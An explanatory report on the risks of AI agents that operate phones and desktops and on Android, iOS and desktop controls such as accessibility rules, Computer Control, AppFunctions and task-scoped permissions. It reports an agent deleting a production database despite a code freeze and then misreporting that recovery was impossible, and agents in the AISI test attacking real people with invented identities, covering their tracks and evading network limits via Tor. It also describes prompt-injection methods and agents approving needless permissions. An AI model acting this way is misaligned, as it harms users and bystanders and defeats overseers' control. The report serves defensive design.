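# App-store review and sandboxing rules for AI agents that control phones and computers

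## What a device-controlling agent does and how it causes damage

A device-controlling agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a phone or a computer. It opens apps, taps buttons, fills in forms and edits files, whereas a chatbot answers in text. Google's Gemini does this on a few recent Android phones, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell developers tools that let a model control a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The user gives the task to an assistant, the app through which they use the agent. The apps the agent then operates are its target apps.

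The operating system, such as Android, iOS, Windows or macOS, is the software that runs the device and decides what each program on it may do. It does this mainly through permissions and sandboxes. A permission lets an app use a capability, such as the camera, or reach some data, such as the contact list, and the operating system blocks that access for any app without the permission. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, apps and network that a program can reach. Most phone apps come from an app store, whose owner checks them before distributing them. One company, the platform owner, usually controls both a phone's operating system and its main app store. The platform owner is Google on Android and Apple on the iPhone.

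Platform owners designed app review and sandboxing for apps that mostly don't interact with other apps. An agent is useful because it reads in one place and acts in another, on behalf of a user who may not be watching. Which of the existing controls still work on agents, and who sets the new ones, depends a good deal on how agents operate and where the damage comes from.

### The loop

An agent looks at the screen, picks an action, performs it and looks again. 9to5Google tried this on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra with the request "order a spicy chicken sandwich from Popeye's on Uber Eats". Gemini handles such a request by screen automation, meaning that it controls the target app by reading its screen and imitating taps and typing. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a developer guide to Android's framework for this kind of work, gives the typical sequence. For the sandwich it would run roughly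 like this:

1. The assistant requests a session from the operating system and names the app it wants, here Uber Eats. One session can cover up to six apps, and only one session can run at a time.
2. The system shows a dialog, and the user allows or refuses.
3. The system starts Uber Eats in the background on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software.
4. The agent takes a screenshot. From the picture the model infers that this is the home page and picks an action, say a tap on the search box. The tap goes through, the page changes, and the agent takes another screenshot. It types the restaurant's name, looks, opens the menu, looks, puts the sandwich in the cart.
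5. At checkout the agent stops. The phone vibrates, and the user takes over, chooses a tip for the driver and places the order.

Gemini also skipped the pages where Uber Eats offers extras. This matters little for a sandwich order, but the user had not told Gemini to do it. An agent makes a choice like this each time it goes through its loop.

The cycle is the same on a desktop, and the developer documentation describes it in more detail. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model returns a request, such as a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, and a separate program carries out the click and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model requests nothing further or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same arrangement. The separate program is a natural place for a check, since every action passes through it. But a model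 can now return several actions in a single turn (click, type, press return), so a check made once per turn could come after a form has been submitted. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to make the check before each action in the batch.

This loop can cause damage in four ways: the agent can make a mistake, it can follow an instruction planted in the material it reads, the agent or an add-on can be malicious from the start, or the model can choose harmful conduct to complete its task. Planted instructions and malicious add-ons require an attacker. Defences that only keep attackers out therefore do nothing to prevent mistakes or harmful choices by the model, which can happen without one.

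### Mistakes

Many mistakes begin when the agent's picture of the screen differs from the real screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an open-source desktop agent. A user tells the agent to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent shrinks its own window to a transparent status panel, types the greeting correctly, then clicks where it sees the send button. But its panel is covering the button and receives the click, so the message is never sent. The software had not checked which window would receive the click.

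Shao and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 problem reports from 40 such applications and confirmed 99 distinct faults. They then searched the other applications for each fault, which brought the count to 335 failures. In 119 of these, over a third, the agent did the wrong thing and no error stopped it. The most common fault, present in 65 per cent of the applications, was not checking whether the last step had made progress before taking the next. These figures do not measure how often agents fail, because the study started from complaints. Most of the applications were also less than a year old, and only seven of the 40 ran on phones. The study does establish that silent failure is common in this kind of software and that much of it arises in the code connecting the model to the screen, where a better model would not automatically help.

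The large vendors describe similar behaviour in their own products. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after every step. Google's help page for screen automation, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, lists possible errors that include tapping the wrong item, making a purchase without the user's permission and reporting that a task is finished when it is not. Google adds that the user is responsible for what Gemini does, including purchases.

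In the best-known mistake so far, a user lost a database, at least for a while. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using Replit's agent, which builds and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live records.

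Both of Lemkin's safeguards were instructions to the model, and neither removed its ability to delete data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that an agent working in development had been able to reach production data, which "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases that weekend to prevent this. According to Fortune (2025), it also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change live code.

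The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not work in this case, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. This second error deserves as much attention as the first, because a user who believed the agent would have given up on records that still existed. Press accounts focused more on the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware reports that it also scored the disaster at 95 out of 100. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is more generated text, and it is weak evidence of the cause. The incident seems most likely to have been a mistake. Replit's agent was a coding agent that worked with databases and code more than with on-screen buttons, but a phone agent that can delete from a photo library poses much the same risk.

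Phone agents can also cause damage when the user's request is harmless. For *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 204 recorded runs on emulated Android phones, half of them unsafe, and sorted the dangers into ten categories. Seven of the categories cover problems the agent causes while carrying out a harmless request, including destructive operations, privacy violations and doing more than the user wanted. The researchers wrote the instructions to provoke unsafe behavior, so the share of unsafe runs is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm in daily use.

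### Instructions from somebody else

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Agents are vulnerable because they have to read whatever is on the screen, and the model receives the screen's contents and the user's request as much the same kind of input. A restaurant's menu, for example, can contain a line phrased as an instruction. Google says an agent might then place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app's chat, but does not report that any of this has happened.

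The attacker here only needs to put text where the agent will read it, and can do so without access to the device or a flaw in the operating system. The text can be invisible to the user but readable by the agent, so watching the screen is only a partial defence.

Vendors have trained their models to resist prompt injection but do not consider the problem solved. Anthropic writes that Claude sometimes follows commands in content "even when they conflict with your instructions". A second model scans each screenshot for likely injections and, when it finds one, steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Anthropic still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions. OpenAI tells developers to count only the user's direct instructions as permission and to treat everything else on the screen, including web pages, emails and documents, as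 untrusted, however urgent it looks. That rule is right, but the model that has to apply it is the same one the attacker is trying to fool.

During a British government test in July 2026, an AI agent attempted an injection attack by planting instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding assistants would pick them up and carry them out. An injection attack may therefore come from an agent, without any human having wanted it.

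An attacker can also publish a malicious agent or extension that looks useful, instead of tricking an existing agent with text. Once the user installs it and grants it permissions, the harmful code runs with the user's authority.

### Harm that the model chooses

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, is the clearest documented case of a model choosing harmful actions on its own. AISI was measuring how well frontier models can hack. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It worked in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave it live internet access and ran it without vendor filters against dangerous cyber behaviour.

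In ten of the runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

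The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there, and has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

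No agent broke out of the virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents did harm through the internet connection, which AISI had opened so that they could download tools. AISI lists fine-grained network limits and live monitoring of runs among the missing controls. It had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because models with alignment training had not seemed to need the instruction. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, which must have pushed it toward outside systems. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

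In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Its task was to attack such characters, so the attack could have been a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the situation just before the attack, with simulated tools in place of the internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real and unconnected person. For each version, they let the model carry on and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With more evidence, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, it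 still went ahead in three of 25 samples.

That result is hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of notes for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers keep. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that real people would suffer. This evidence is limited because all the reruns were simulations and a model may have recognised this; the researchers left out GPT-6 Astra for that reason. A hacking exercise with the filters off is also very different from an everyday task such as ordering lunch, and AISI does not know how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

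Anthropic has examined other cybersecurity incidents and found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 worked hard to get a harmful package onto PyPI, the public collection that supplies most software written in Python. The package would have affected anyone who installed it in the same way as a malicious add-on, even though no malicious person was behind it.

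A barrier usually stops an agent that has clicked the wrong button by mistake, but an agent that chooses to get past it may find a way round. Mythos 5, for example, used Tor to get round some of the network restrictions it met at GitHub. Controls therefore have to hold even when a capable agent is looking for gaps in them. UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that its own laboratory environment must prevent harm by agents "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

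### Why ordinary app security falls short

Conventional app security assumes that what a program does is settled when the user installs it. A store can then examine the app once, the user can grant permissions once, and both decisions hold until the next update. This was never quite true, since apps have long loaded web pages and taken instructions from remote servers, but a developer still wrote each of the app's functions, and a reviewer could look for the bad ones. An agent may have no bad function to find. The same code takes screenshots and delivers taps whether the agent is buying a sandwich or sending a stranger the user's address, and Lemkin's agent needed no new code to delete his database. The difference lies in the text the agent has just read and the model's response to it, neither of which existed when the app was reviewed.

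Permissions become less precise in the same way. Users can see that something is off when a torch app asks to read their contact list, but a single permission to operate other apps lets an assistant do much of what a person could do in them. OpenAI tells developers that an agent can reach the same sites, forms and workflows as a person, and that they should treat this as a security boundary.

Apps also assume that a person makes each tap and has read the button first. A shopping app treats a tap on "place order" as consent, and an "are you sure?" box protects a file only if whoever answers it is able to doubt the action. On Android, an assistant can now send taps, swipes and typing to an app whose developer has changed nothing to allow it. Screen automation works because the app responds as it would to a person. Gemini hands the Uber Eats checkout back to the user, so the user still makes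 the last tap. Google chose this for Gemini. Android's framework lets an assistant hand back control, but the guide does not make this a condition of access.

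## How an agent reaches other apps

Phone operating systems isolate apps from each other, so an agent can read or operate another app only through a channel that the system provides. The three main channels are accessibility services, screen automation and typed actions. The channel determines how much of the agent's work the platform owner can see and how selectively the owner can block it. The differences show in an everyday request such as "Reorder the groceries I bought last week", an example from Google's guide to Computer Control, the Android framework for screen automation.

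### Accessibility services

An accessibility service is an operating-system interface, built for people with disabilities, that lets one app read and operate the screens of others. A screen reader, for example, uses it to read each button's label aloud and press the one a blind user picks. An agent needs the same abilities, and the interface provides them in almost any app without the app's developer having to do anything. To reorder groceries, the agent would open the shop's app, read the labels on the screen, find the past orders and press the button next to last week's.

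Google Play, Google's app store, bars agents from reaching other apps through Android's accessibility interface. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use of the interface that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". The wording took effect on 28 January 2026, and Google presented it as a clarification of existing rules. In its notice of the change, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, Google argues that such an app can change settings without permission, get round Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

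An app may still automate other apps if it follows static rules that a human has written, of the form "if X happens, do Y". A developer could therefore sell an app that opens the grocery shop every Friday at six and presses "reorder", provided a person had specified each step. The app could not let a model look for the button or pick a substitute for sold-out milk. This rule separates apps by who does the planning, which does not quite match how much harm they can do. A script will press the same spot even after the shop has redesigned its page, because it cannot notice the change. But a reviewer can read a script and know what it will do, which is not possible with a model's future decisions.

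The other exception lets a verified accessibility tool act autonomously, as long as this serves its core purpose of helping people with disabilities. Its developer sets a flag in the app, tells Google which disabilities the app serves and who its users are, and supplies a video of the service in use. Screen readers qualify, as do systems for controlling a phone by switch, voice or braille.

A general assistant does not qualify as an accessibility tool, even if disabled people find it useful, because helping them is not its primary purpose. Google gives the example of a voice-activated assistant for a large population that would help users with motor impairments in some situations. Google also lists assistants and automation tools, along with password managers and antivirus software, among apps that are not accessibility tools. An agent could therefore reorder the groceries if it was designed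 for blind shoppers, but not if it was sold to everybody. Apps that do not qualify may still use the interface for other purposes if they explain the use inside the app, obtain separate consent and file a declaration.

Google enforces these rules mostly through its app store. Android can identify which app holds an accessibility service and cut that app off, but it has no evident way to tell whether a script or a model chose a tap, because both kinds of tap arrive through the same interface. Google therefore has to rely on declarations, videos and review, backed by the threat of suspending the app or closing the developer's account. The policy covers only apps on Google Play, and Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

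In Android 17, users can block agents from the accessibility interface by turning on Advanced Protection, a stricter security mode. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that only apps classified as accessibility tools can use the interface when the mode is on, so launchers and automation tools also lose access. In an earlier test version, Android Authority found that when the mode was off, users could grant access to any app.

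### Screen automation through Computer Control

Computer Control gives selected assistants much the same abilities, but on a separate display that Android creates and can close. The sandwich order described earlier took this route. Two unofficial readings of Android's published source code, one by a developer who writes as utzcoz (2026) and the other in aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, fill in what the system does at each step. For the groceries it would go like this:

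1. The assistant asks Android for a session and names the grocery app as its target. It needs a special permission, which Android grants only to apps that carry a signing certificate it recognises. The certificate is a cryptographic mark that identifies an app's developer.
2. Android shows a dialog in which the user can allow the session, always allow such sessions or refuse. The dialog filters out taps made through another window, so a malicious app cannot easily trick the user into pressing "Allow". Android also refuses to open a session while the phone is locked.
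3. Android gives the virtual display its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard. The grocery app runs there with its existing data, so the user's account and past orders are available.
4. The model picks an action from each screenshot. Android turns a tap into a finger going down and up at one point on the screen. It turns a swipe into a series of small movements lasting about half a second, and it puts text directly into the field. Then it waits for the screen to settle, for two seconds after a tap and three after an app launch, before signalling that the assistant can look again. A reorder with 20 taps would include 40 seconds of waiting.
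5. When the cart is full, the assistant can move the app to the phone's real display, where the user checks the order and pays. The user can also watch a live copy of the virtual display and take over earlier. The session ends when the assistant closes it or crashes, or when Android shuts it down.

At the session level, Android can therefore identify the assistant and the target apps, and it can refuse or end the whole session. It also permanently blocks agents from controlling the permission controller, the component that handles permission requests. Otherwise, an agent could open its own permission settings and press "Allow".

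The limit on target apps has been less firm. Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a change to Android's code, set out three possible policies. The strict policy confines a session to the apps named in the request, a relaxed one adds apps that have no launcher icon, and the loosest allows everything except the permission controller. Komsiyski's *Allow launching applications not pre-declared in ComputerControlSession* then let assistants launch other apps during a session even under the strict policy, as a temporary measure until Android could ask for consent for each app. Gemini was asking for consent app by app in November 2026, so the exception may no longer be needed.

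Inside the session, Android has much less information about what the agent is doing. It receives a tap as a pair of coordinates, and the same point can be "add milk" on one page and "place order" on the next. Only the grocery app's code connects the point to an action. A platform owner cannot easily enforce a rule such as "never buy anything" at this level, because nothing in the tap identifies it as a purchase. Whether Gemini stops before payment depends on whether it recognises the checkout page.

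### Which limits have changed

A May 2026 version of Google's guide limits Computer Control to six target apps and one session at a time, and restricts it to assistants that the manufacturer has preloaded on the phone. In March, utzcoz had found a maximum of five simultaneous sessions in the code. Google may have lowered the session limit since then, or its guide may give a stricter limit than the code enforces. The six-app limit shows no sign of having changed.

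The restriction to preloaded assistants, which Europe's 2026 order on Android targets, was still in place in August. That month, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* described Computer Control as an upcoming interface for a preloaded assistant. It said that the assistant "is in control" when an agent uses this interface, whereas developers are "fully in control" with typed actions.

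The number of apps that Gemini can automate has grown quickly. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026), who runs product management for Android development at Google, told developers in February that screen automation would give them "agentic reach with zero code". This applies only to apps that Google has selected. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found them listed in a file that Google sends to phones from its servers. Gemini's automation started in March with six apps, and in July Google said it supported more than 40. On 12 November the list for the stable version of Android 17 had 114, eight more than two days before. The 134 in Siddiqui's title also counts 20 entries that only a test version receives.

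Each entry on the list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a modified copy of a grocery app would not qualify. The list also has commercial effects. In India, it includes the delivery apps Blinkit and Zomato but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which Gemini cannot operate. Developers cannot get onto the list by changing their apps. Being listed also does not guarantee that Gemini will automate an app directly. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Gemini did not yet do so for them.

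In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) describes asking Gemini in late November to add a few grocery items on Blinkit and repeat a Zomato coffee order from some weeks earlier. Gemini managed both after "a bit of back-and-forth" and left the payment to Singh. Gemini also took Siddiqui's Zomato order as far as payment. It got past a page about dark mode, chose the right portion size, and added the dish and a free dessert to the cart. A handful of errands by two reviewers is too few to establish a failure rate, but the tests show that the method can handle ordinary apps that nobody had adapted for it.

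### Typed actions through AppFunctions

A typed action is a named function with defined inputs that an app offers to agents, such as "create note". The agent sends the name and inputs, and the app runs the function, so the agent doesn't have to find a button on the screen. Google's system for typed actions is AppFunctions, available from Android 16. It works much like the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools on servers, except that the functions run on the phone.

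Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how an assistant uses functions in other apps. The developer writes a function and describes in plain language what it does and what each input means. A software library turns the descriptions into a file, which Android indexes. When the user asks for something, the assistant searches the index, picks a function and fills in the inputs. In Google's example of a to-do app, "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM" becomes a call to createTask with a title, a time and a place. The app can reject a bad call and return the reason.

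A grocery shop would need perhaps two functions, one to list past orders and one to put an old order back in the cart. The agent would request the list, choose last week's order and send its number. The shop could also leave out a payment function, so that no agent could pay through this channel, whatever it had read or concluded. That is a firmer limit than an instruction to stop at checkout. An agent could still send the wrong order number and get the wrong groceries.

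Each request names a function, so Android has more information here than during screen automation. According to utzcoz, before the system passes a call to the app, it checks who is calling, whether an employer's policy allows the call on a managed phone, whether this assistant has access to this app, and whether the function is switched on. Android can therefore block one function and leave the others working. An app can also switch off its own functions.

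Android's record of each call is less thorough than these checks. It stores the assistant, the app, the time, the duration and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule, and it deletes entries after seven days. The fields that utzcoz and aospbooks list do not include the function's name or inputs. A user who found a strange grocery order could learn from this log that Gemini had called the shop's app at 6:02, but not what it had asked for. The call also runs in the background, so the user cannot watch it as they could watch screen automation.

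In Android 17, the values that show the target app which assistant is calling and who signed it will also become blank, according to Google's technical reference, *android.app.appfunctions*. Google advises developers to treat all callers alike so that functions behave predictably. Inside the function, a shop will not be able to treat an assistant it trusts differently from one it distrusts, so Android's list of approved assistants becomes the main filter.

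Android deliberately keeps that list short. An ordinary app can call its own functions, but Android gives the permission to call other apps' functions only to "authorized system assistants". An independent developer who wants to sell an assistant through Google Play therefore cannot use any of the three channels. Google Play bars accessibility services for this use, and the other two channels need permissions that the developer cannot get. The assistant can still connect to a shop's server, if the shop runs one for agents, but then it is not operating the app on the phone.

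To make an app's functions available to Gemini, the developer also has to go through Google by applying to a preview programme, registering the app and submitting it. Until the app is published, only named testers can use its functions with Gemini. Even so, access has widened since the May 2026 version of Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, which described a private preview with trusted testers.

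Few apps support AppFunctions so far. The February announcement showed Gemini fetching cat pictures from Samsung's photo gallery, and mentioned calendars, notes and to-do lists. Gemini can also use "connected apps", Google's term for services that Gemini reaches without operating their screens. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in August that Google's help pages listed 41 of them, most available only in the United States and in English. Not all of these necessarily use AppFunctions, because a connected app can also work through a server.

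When a connected app can do the job, Gemini uses it instead of automating the screen. Google's help page adds that screen automation does not work on apps that are available as connected apps. Singh found that Google's own connected services worked perfectly, but that screen automation was "surprisingly less frustrating" than the connections to other companies' apps. This is one person's impression, but an agent on the screen can try anything the app offers a human, including functions for which the developer wrote no typed action.

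### App Intents and the iPhone

In iOS 27, Siri acts inside other companies' apps through App Intents, Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions. Apps have to adopt App Intents before Siri can find and use their features, as Cult of Mac's *Apple shows how your apps can use Siri AI* (2026) reported from Apple's developer conference in June.

Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes three parts of the system that connects apps to Siri. Entity schemas describe an app's content, such as a past order, and add it to the index for Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. Intent schemas describe what a user can do with that content. View Annotations link what is on the screen to those entities, so a user looking at an order could say "get me this again". Developers do not have to list the phrases that trigger an action, or change their code when Apple improves Siri's language understanding. If a grocery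 shop's app described its orders and a reorder action this way, Siri could repeat an order without taking a screenshot or tapping the screen.

Third-party apps do not appear to have any public way to operate other apps on iOS. Apple's overview describes how an app can offer its content and actions to Siri. It mentions no interface that would let another company's assistant call those actions, and none for reading or tapping another app's screen. The overview may be incomplete, so this is not proof. The same release does let developers build Claude or Gemini into their own apps. A grocery shop could use this to put a shopping agent inside its app, but it would not give that agent access to the user's calendar app, or give the Gemini app access to the shop's app.

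### Desktops

Desktop systems are more open than phones. On macOS, an app from any developer can read the screen and send clicks and keystrokes once the user approves it in system settings. On Windows, a long-standing accessibility interface called UI Automation lets ordinary programs read and operate each other's windows, though programs running with administrator rights have some protection. Many programs on both systems come from outside the platform owner's store, so a store rule like Google Play's would not apply to them.

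Google has used this openness itself. Friedman (2026), in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, announced on 19 November that Gemini's Mac app can now move through apps and websites to do repetitive tasks. Google is a third-party developer on the Mac, as it is on the iPhone. A user could have Gemini reorder groceries in a Mac browser, and the operating system would not restrict it to a list of approved shops. This openness also weakens the boundary around the agent, because a desktop agent often works on the user's real screen and can reach all the user's windows.

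### The channels compared

The table sets the phone channels side by side. The entries for typed actions describe AppFunctions unless they name Apple.

| | Accessibility service | Computer Control | Typed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps within reach | Almost any app, but Google Play bars autonomous agents | 114 listed apps on stable Android 17 in November 2026 | Only apps whose developers have added actions |
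| Work for the target app's developer | None | None, if Google lists the app | Write, describe and test each action; register with Google for use by Gemini, or adopt App Intents for Siri |
| Precision of control | The agent must find the right button or field | The agent must read the screen correctly and tap the right point | Exact function and inputs, though the agent can choose the wrong ones |
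| What the system can block | The whole service | An assistant, a target app or a session | An assistant, a target app or a single function |
| Exposure to injected text | High: everything on the screen, including hidden labels | High: everything on the screen, and possibly hidden labels | Lower: descriptions of functions and the data they return |

App developers attach hidden labels to buttons and pictures so that screen readers can speak them. Sighted users never see these labels, but accessibility services read them. Google's guide to Computer Control mentions only screenshots, but aospbooks found code that also lets the assistant read the labels and positions of items on the virtual display. That should help an agent hit the right button, but a user who watches the live view carefully could still miss an instruction that the agent reads in a label.

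An agent that reorders groceries through the screen sees advertisements, product descriptions and perhaps customer reviews, any of which an outsider may have written. Calling a function that returns last week's order would avoid nearly all of this text. The advantage is smaller when the function returns text that someone else wrote. In one of Google's examples, the user wants to add the ingredients from an emailed recipe to a shopping list, so the assistant calls an email function and then a shopping-list function. The email function has a well-defined interface, but it still returns whatever the sender wrote. An attacker who can get an email into the search results can try to change what goes on the list or make the assistant call another function it has access to.

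Typed actions also give attackers a place to inject text that does not exist when an agent works through screens. An assistant reads the developer's description of each function before it decides what to call, and Google lets developers add guidance for the whole app on how agents should combine its functions. Both kinds of text are meant to influence the agent. A malicious developer could use them to claim that the assistant must first send the user's address to the app, or that a rival's function no longer works. The user would see no sign of this on the screen, and the agent could read the text before it had chosen an app.

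## Permissions for agents

An agent that has reached an app still needs limits on what it may do there. Phones limit ordinary apps through permissions, which the user often grants in a dialog when the app first needs them. Android and iOS both let the user grant location access for one time only, but many grants last until the user withdraws them in the settings.

Cai, Yao and colleagues argue in *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) that ordinary app permissions suit agents badly, because they are granted to an app while an agent's needs depend on the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to register for a new app and fetch the verification code from email. The agent needs to read only one message, but ordinary permissions let it read the whole mailbox and send from it, even after the registration is over.

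An agent can also do harm by combining permissions that do little harm separately. For example, a program that can both read and send mail can leak private messages, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial agent built into a phone's system software, to forward the latest message to a contact. The message contained a verification code, and the agent forwarded it without any attacker being involved. Doubao could capture the screen, imitate any input and run other apps on virtual displays, and nothing limited these permissions to what the task required. It did stay out of some banking and messaging apps, which is safe but prevents it from doing any task that involves them.

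### Authority for one task

A narrower design gives the agent only the overlap of three sets:

authority = (what the user granted) ∩ (what the target app offers) ∩ (what the task needs)

An agent's action has to be within what the user has permitted, what the app offers to agents and what the task needs. Suppose the user says "Email my landlord the signed lease" and has already let the assistant use Contacts, the Documents folder and the mail app. The mail app lets agents search, read, delete and send messages, but not change forwarding rules. The task needs one address, one file and one email.

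| The agent tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the landlord in Contacts | Allowed | The email needs an address |
| Search Documents and open likely files | Allowed | The agent has to find the signed copy |
| Send one email with that file to that address | Allowed | This is the task |
| Look for a scan of the lease in the photo library | Refused | The user never granted access to photos |
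| Forward all future mail to the landlord | Refused | The mail app offers no such function |
| Delete old messages from the landlord | Refused | The task does not need it |
| Send the lease again next week | Refused | The authority ended with the task |

Suppose the lease contains a line in white text telling AI assistants to forward the tenant's bank statements to another address, and the model tries to comply. It may be able to open the statements, because they are also in Documents and the search had to be fairly wide. But it cannot send them, because the only email it is allowed to send is one to the landlord with the lease attached.

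The limit's main attraction is that it holds even when the text has fooled the model. Training alone has not made models immune to such attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers made 272,000 attempts and got all 13 frontier models to comply at least some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

A subtler injection is harder to stop. The hidden line could give a false new email address for the landlord. The agent would then send one email with one lease, as the user asked, but it would go to the attacker. The system can prevent this by taking the landlord's address from Contacts and locking it in before the agent opens any document. But if the address appears only in an old email, the task depends on text that someone else wrote, and the system has to trust that text or ask the user.

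The third set, the permissions the task needs, is the hardest to establish. The user's grants and the app's functions already exist as lists, but the task's needs have to be inferred from a sentence of ordinary language, usually by a model. If the estimate is too narrow, the task fails, and if it is too wide, the agent has extra permissions that an attacker could misuse.

### Android's current settings

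Android's controls mostly cover what the user has granted, and only coarsely. Google's help page lists three choices for screen automation: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". When the setting appeared in a test version of Android, 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reported that "Ask every time" was the default and that the Google app, which runs Gemini, was the only app listed. "Always allow" is a standing grant with no end date and no link to a specific task.

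Later in 2026, users will be able to turn on Gemini's automation for specific apps in the settings, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, a statement of its security principles. Android's Privacy Dashboard will also show which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

Switches like these would suit a user who wants Gemini to use a taxi app but not their email. They would help less with the lease, because once Gemini can automate Outlook, a switch for the app would allow it both to read and to send mail. The list of apps that Siddiqui found also includes Slack, Teams and OneNote. Users can keep Gemini out of an app that Google has listed, but they cannot add apps to the list.

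Google says on a help page that it designed Gemini to keep to the apps and actions relevant to the task, but warns that Gemini's safeguards do not protect against every risk. If this limit depends on the model's own judgement, a prompt injection that fools the model also removes the limit.

### Agents that meet permission dialogs

Target apps also request permissions, sometimes showing the agent a dialog in the middle of its task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026), by a team from four universities in China and Japan, examines how agents handle these dialogs.

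The study used 67 Android tasks in five apps (Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic). At the third step of each task, an Android-style permission dialog replaced the screen. Each of four models ran every task four times, with a different permission request each time, for a total of 1,072 trials. One request was for something the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. The other three ranged from a minor convenience to a serious privacy risk, such as Clock asking for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The right response to these three was to refuse or leave the decision to the user. Three outside experts checked the classification without seeing the models' answers.

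The table gives the share of requests that each model allowed, first with ordinary instructions and then with a four-step check. The check required the model to compare the permission with the task and refuse anything not strictly necessary.

| Model | Unnecessary requests | Needed requests | Unnecessary, with check | Needed, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 100% | 0% | 31.8% |
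| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 95.5% | 1.5% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 74.2% | 0.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 67.6% | 0% | 16.2% |

Nobody was attacking these agents, and the dialogs stated what each app wanted. In one run, Gemini was adding a note to a calendar event when the calendar app requested access to the user's contacts to share playlists. Gemini's visible reasoning described the request as "a bit odd" and unrelated to the task, but it tapped "Allow" to continue. The researchers treat such reasoning only as illustration.

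Controlled comparisons suggest that the agents judged a permission dialog by whether it fit what they were doing rather than whether the task required it. During a calendar task, the four models together allowed a request from Calendar in 26 of 32 trials and an otherwise identical one from PiMusic in none. In another comparison, the playlist request appeared in Calendar's name during both music and calendar tasks, neither of which needed the permission. GPT-5 allowed it in none of 12 music tasks and seven of 14 calendar tasks, and the other three models shifted in the same direction.

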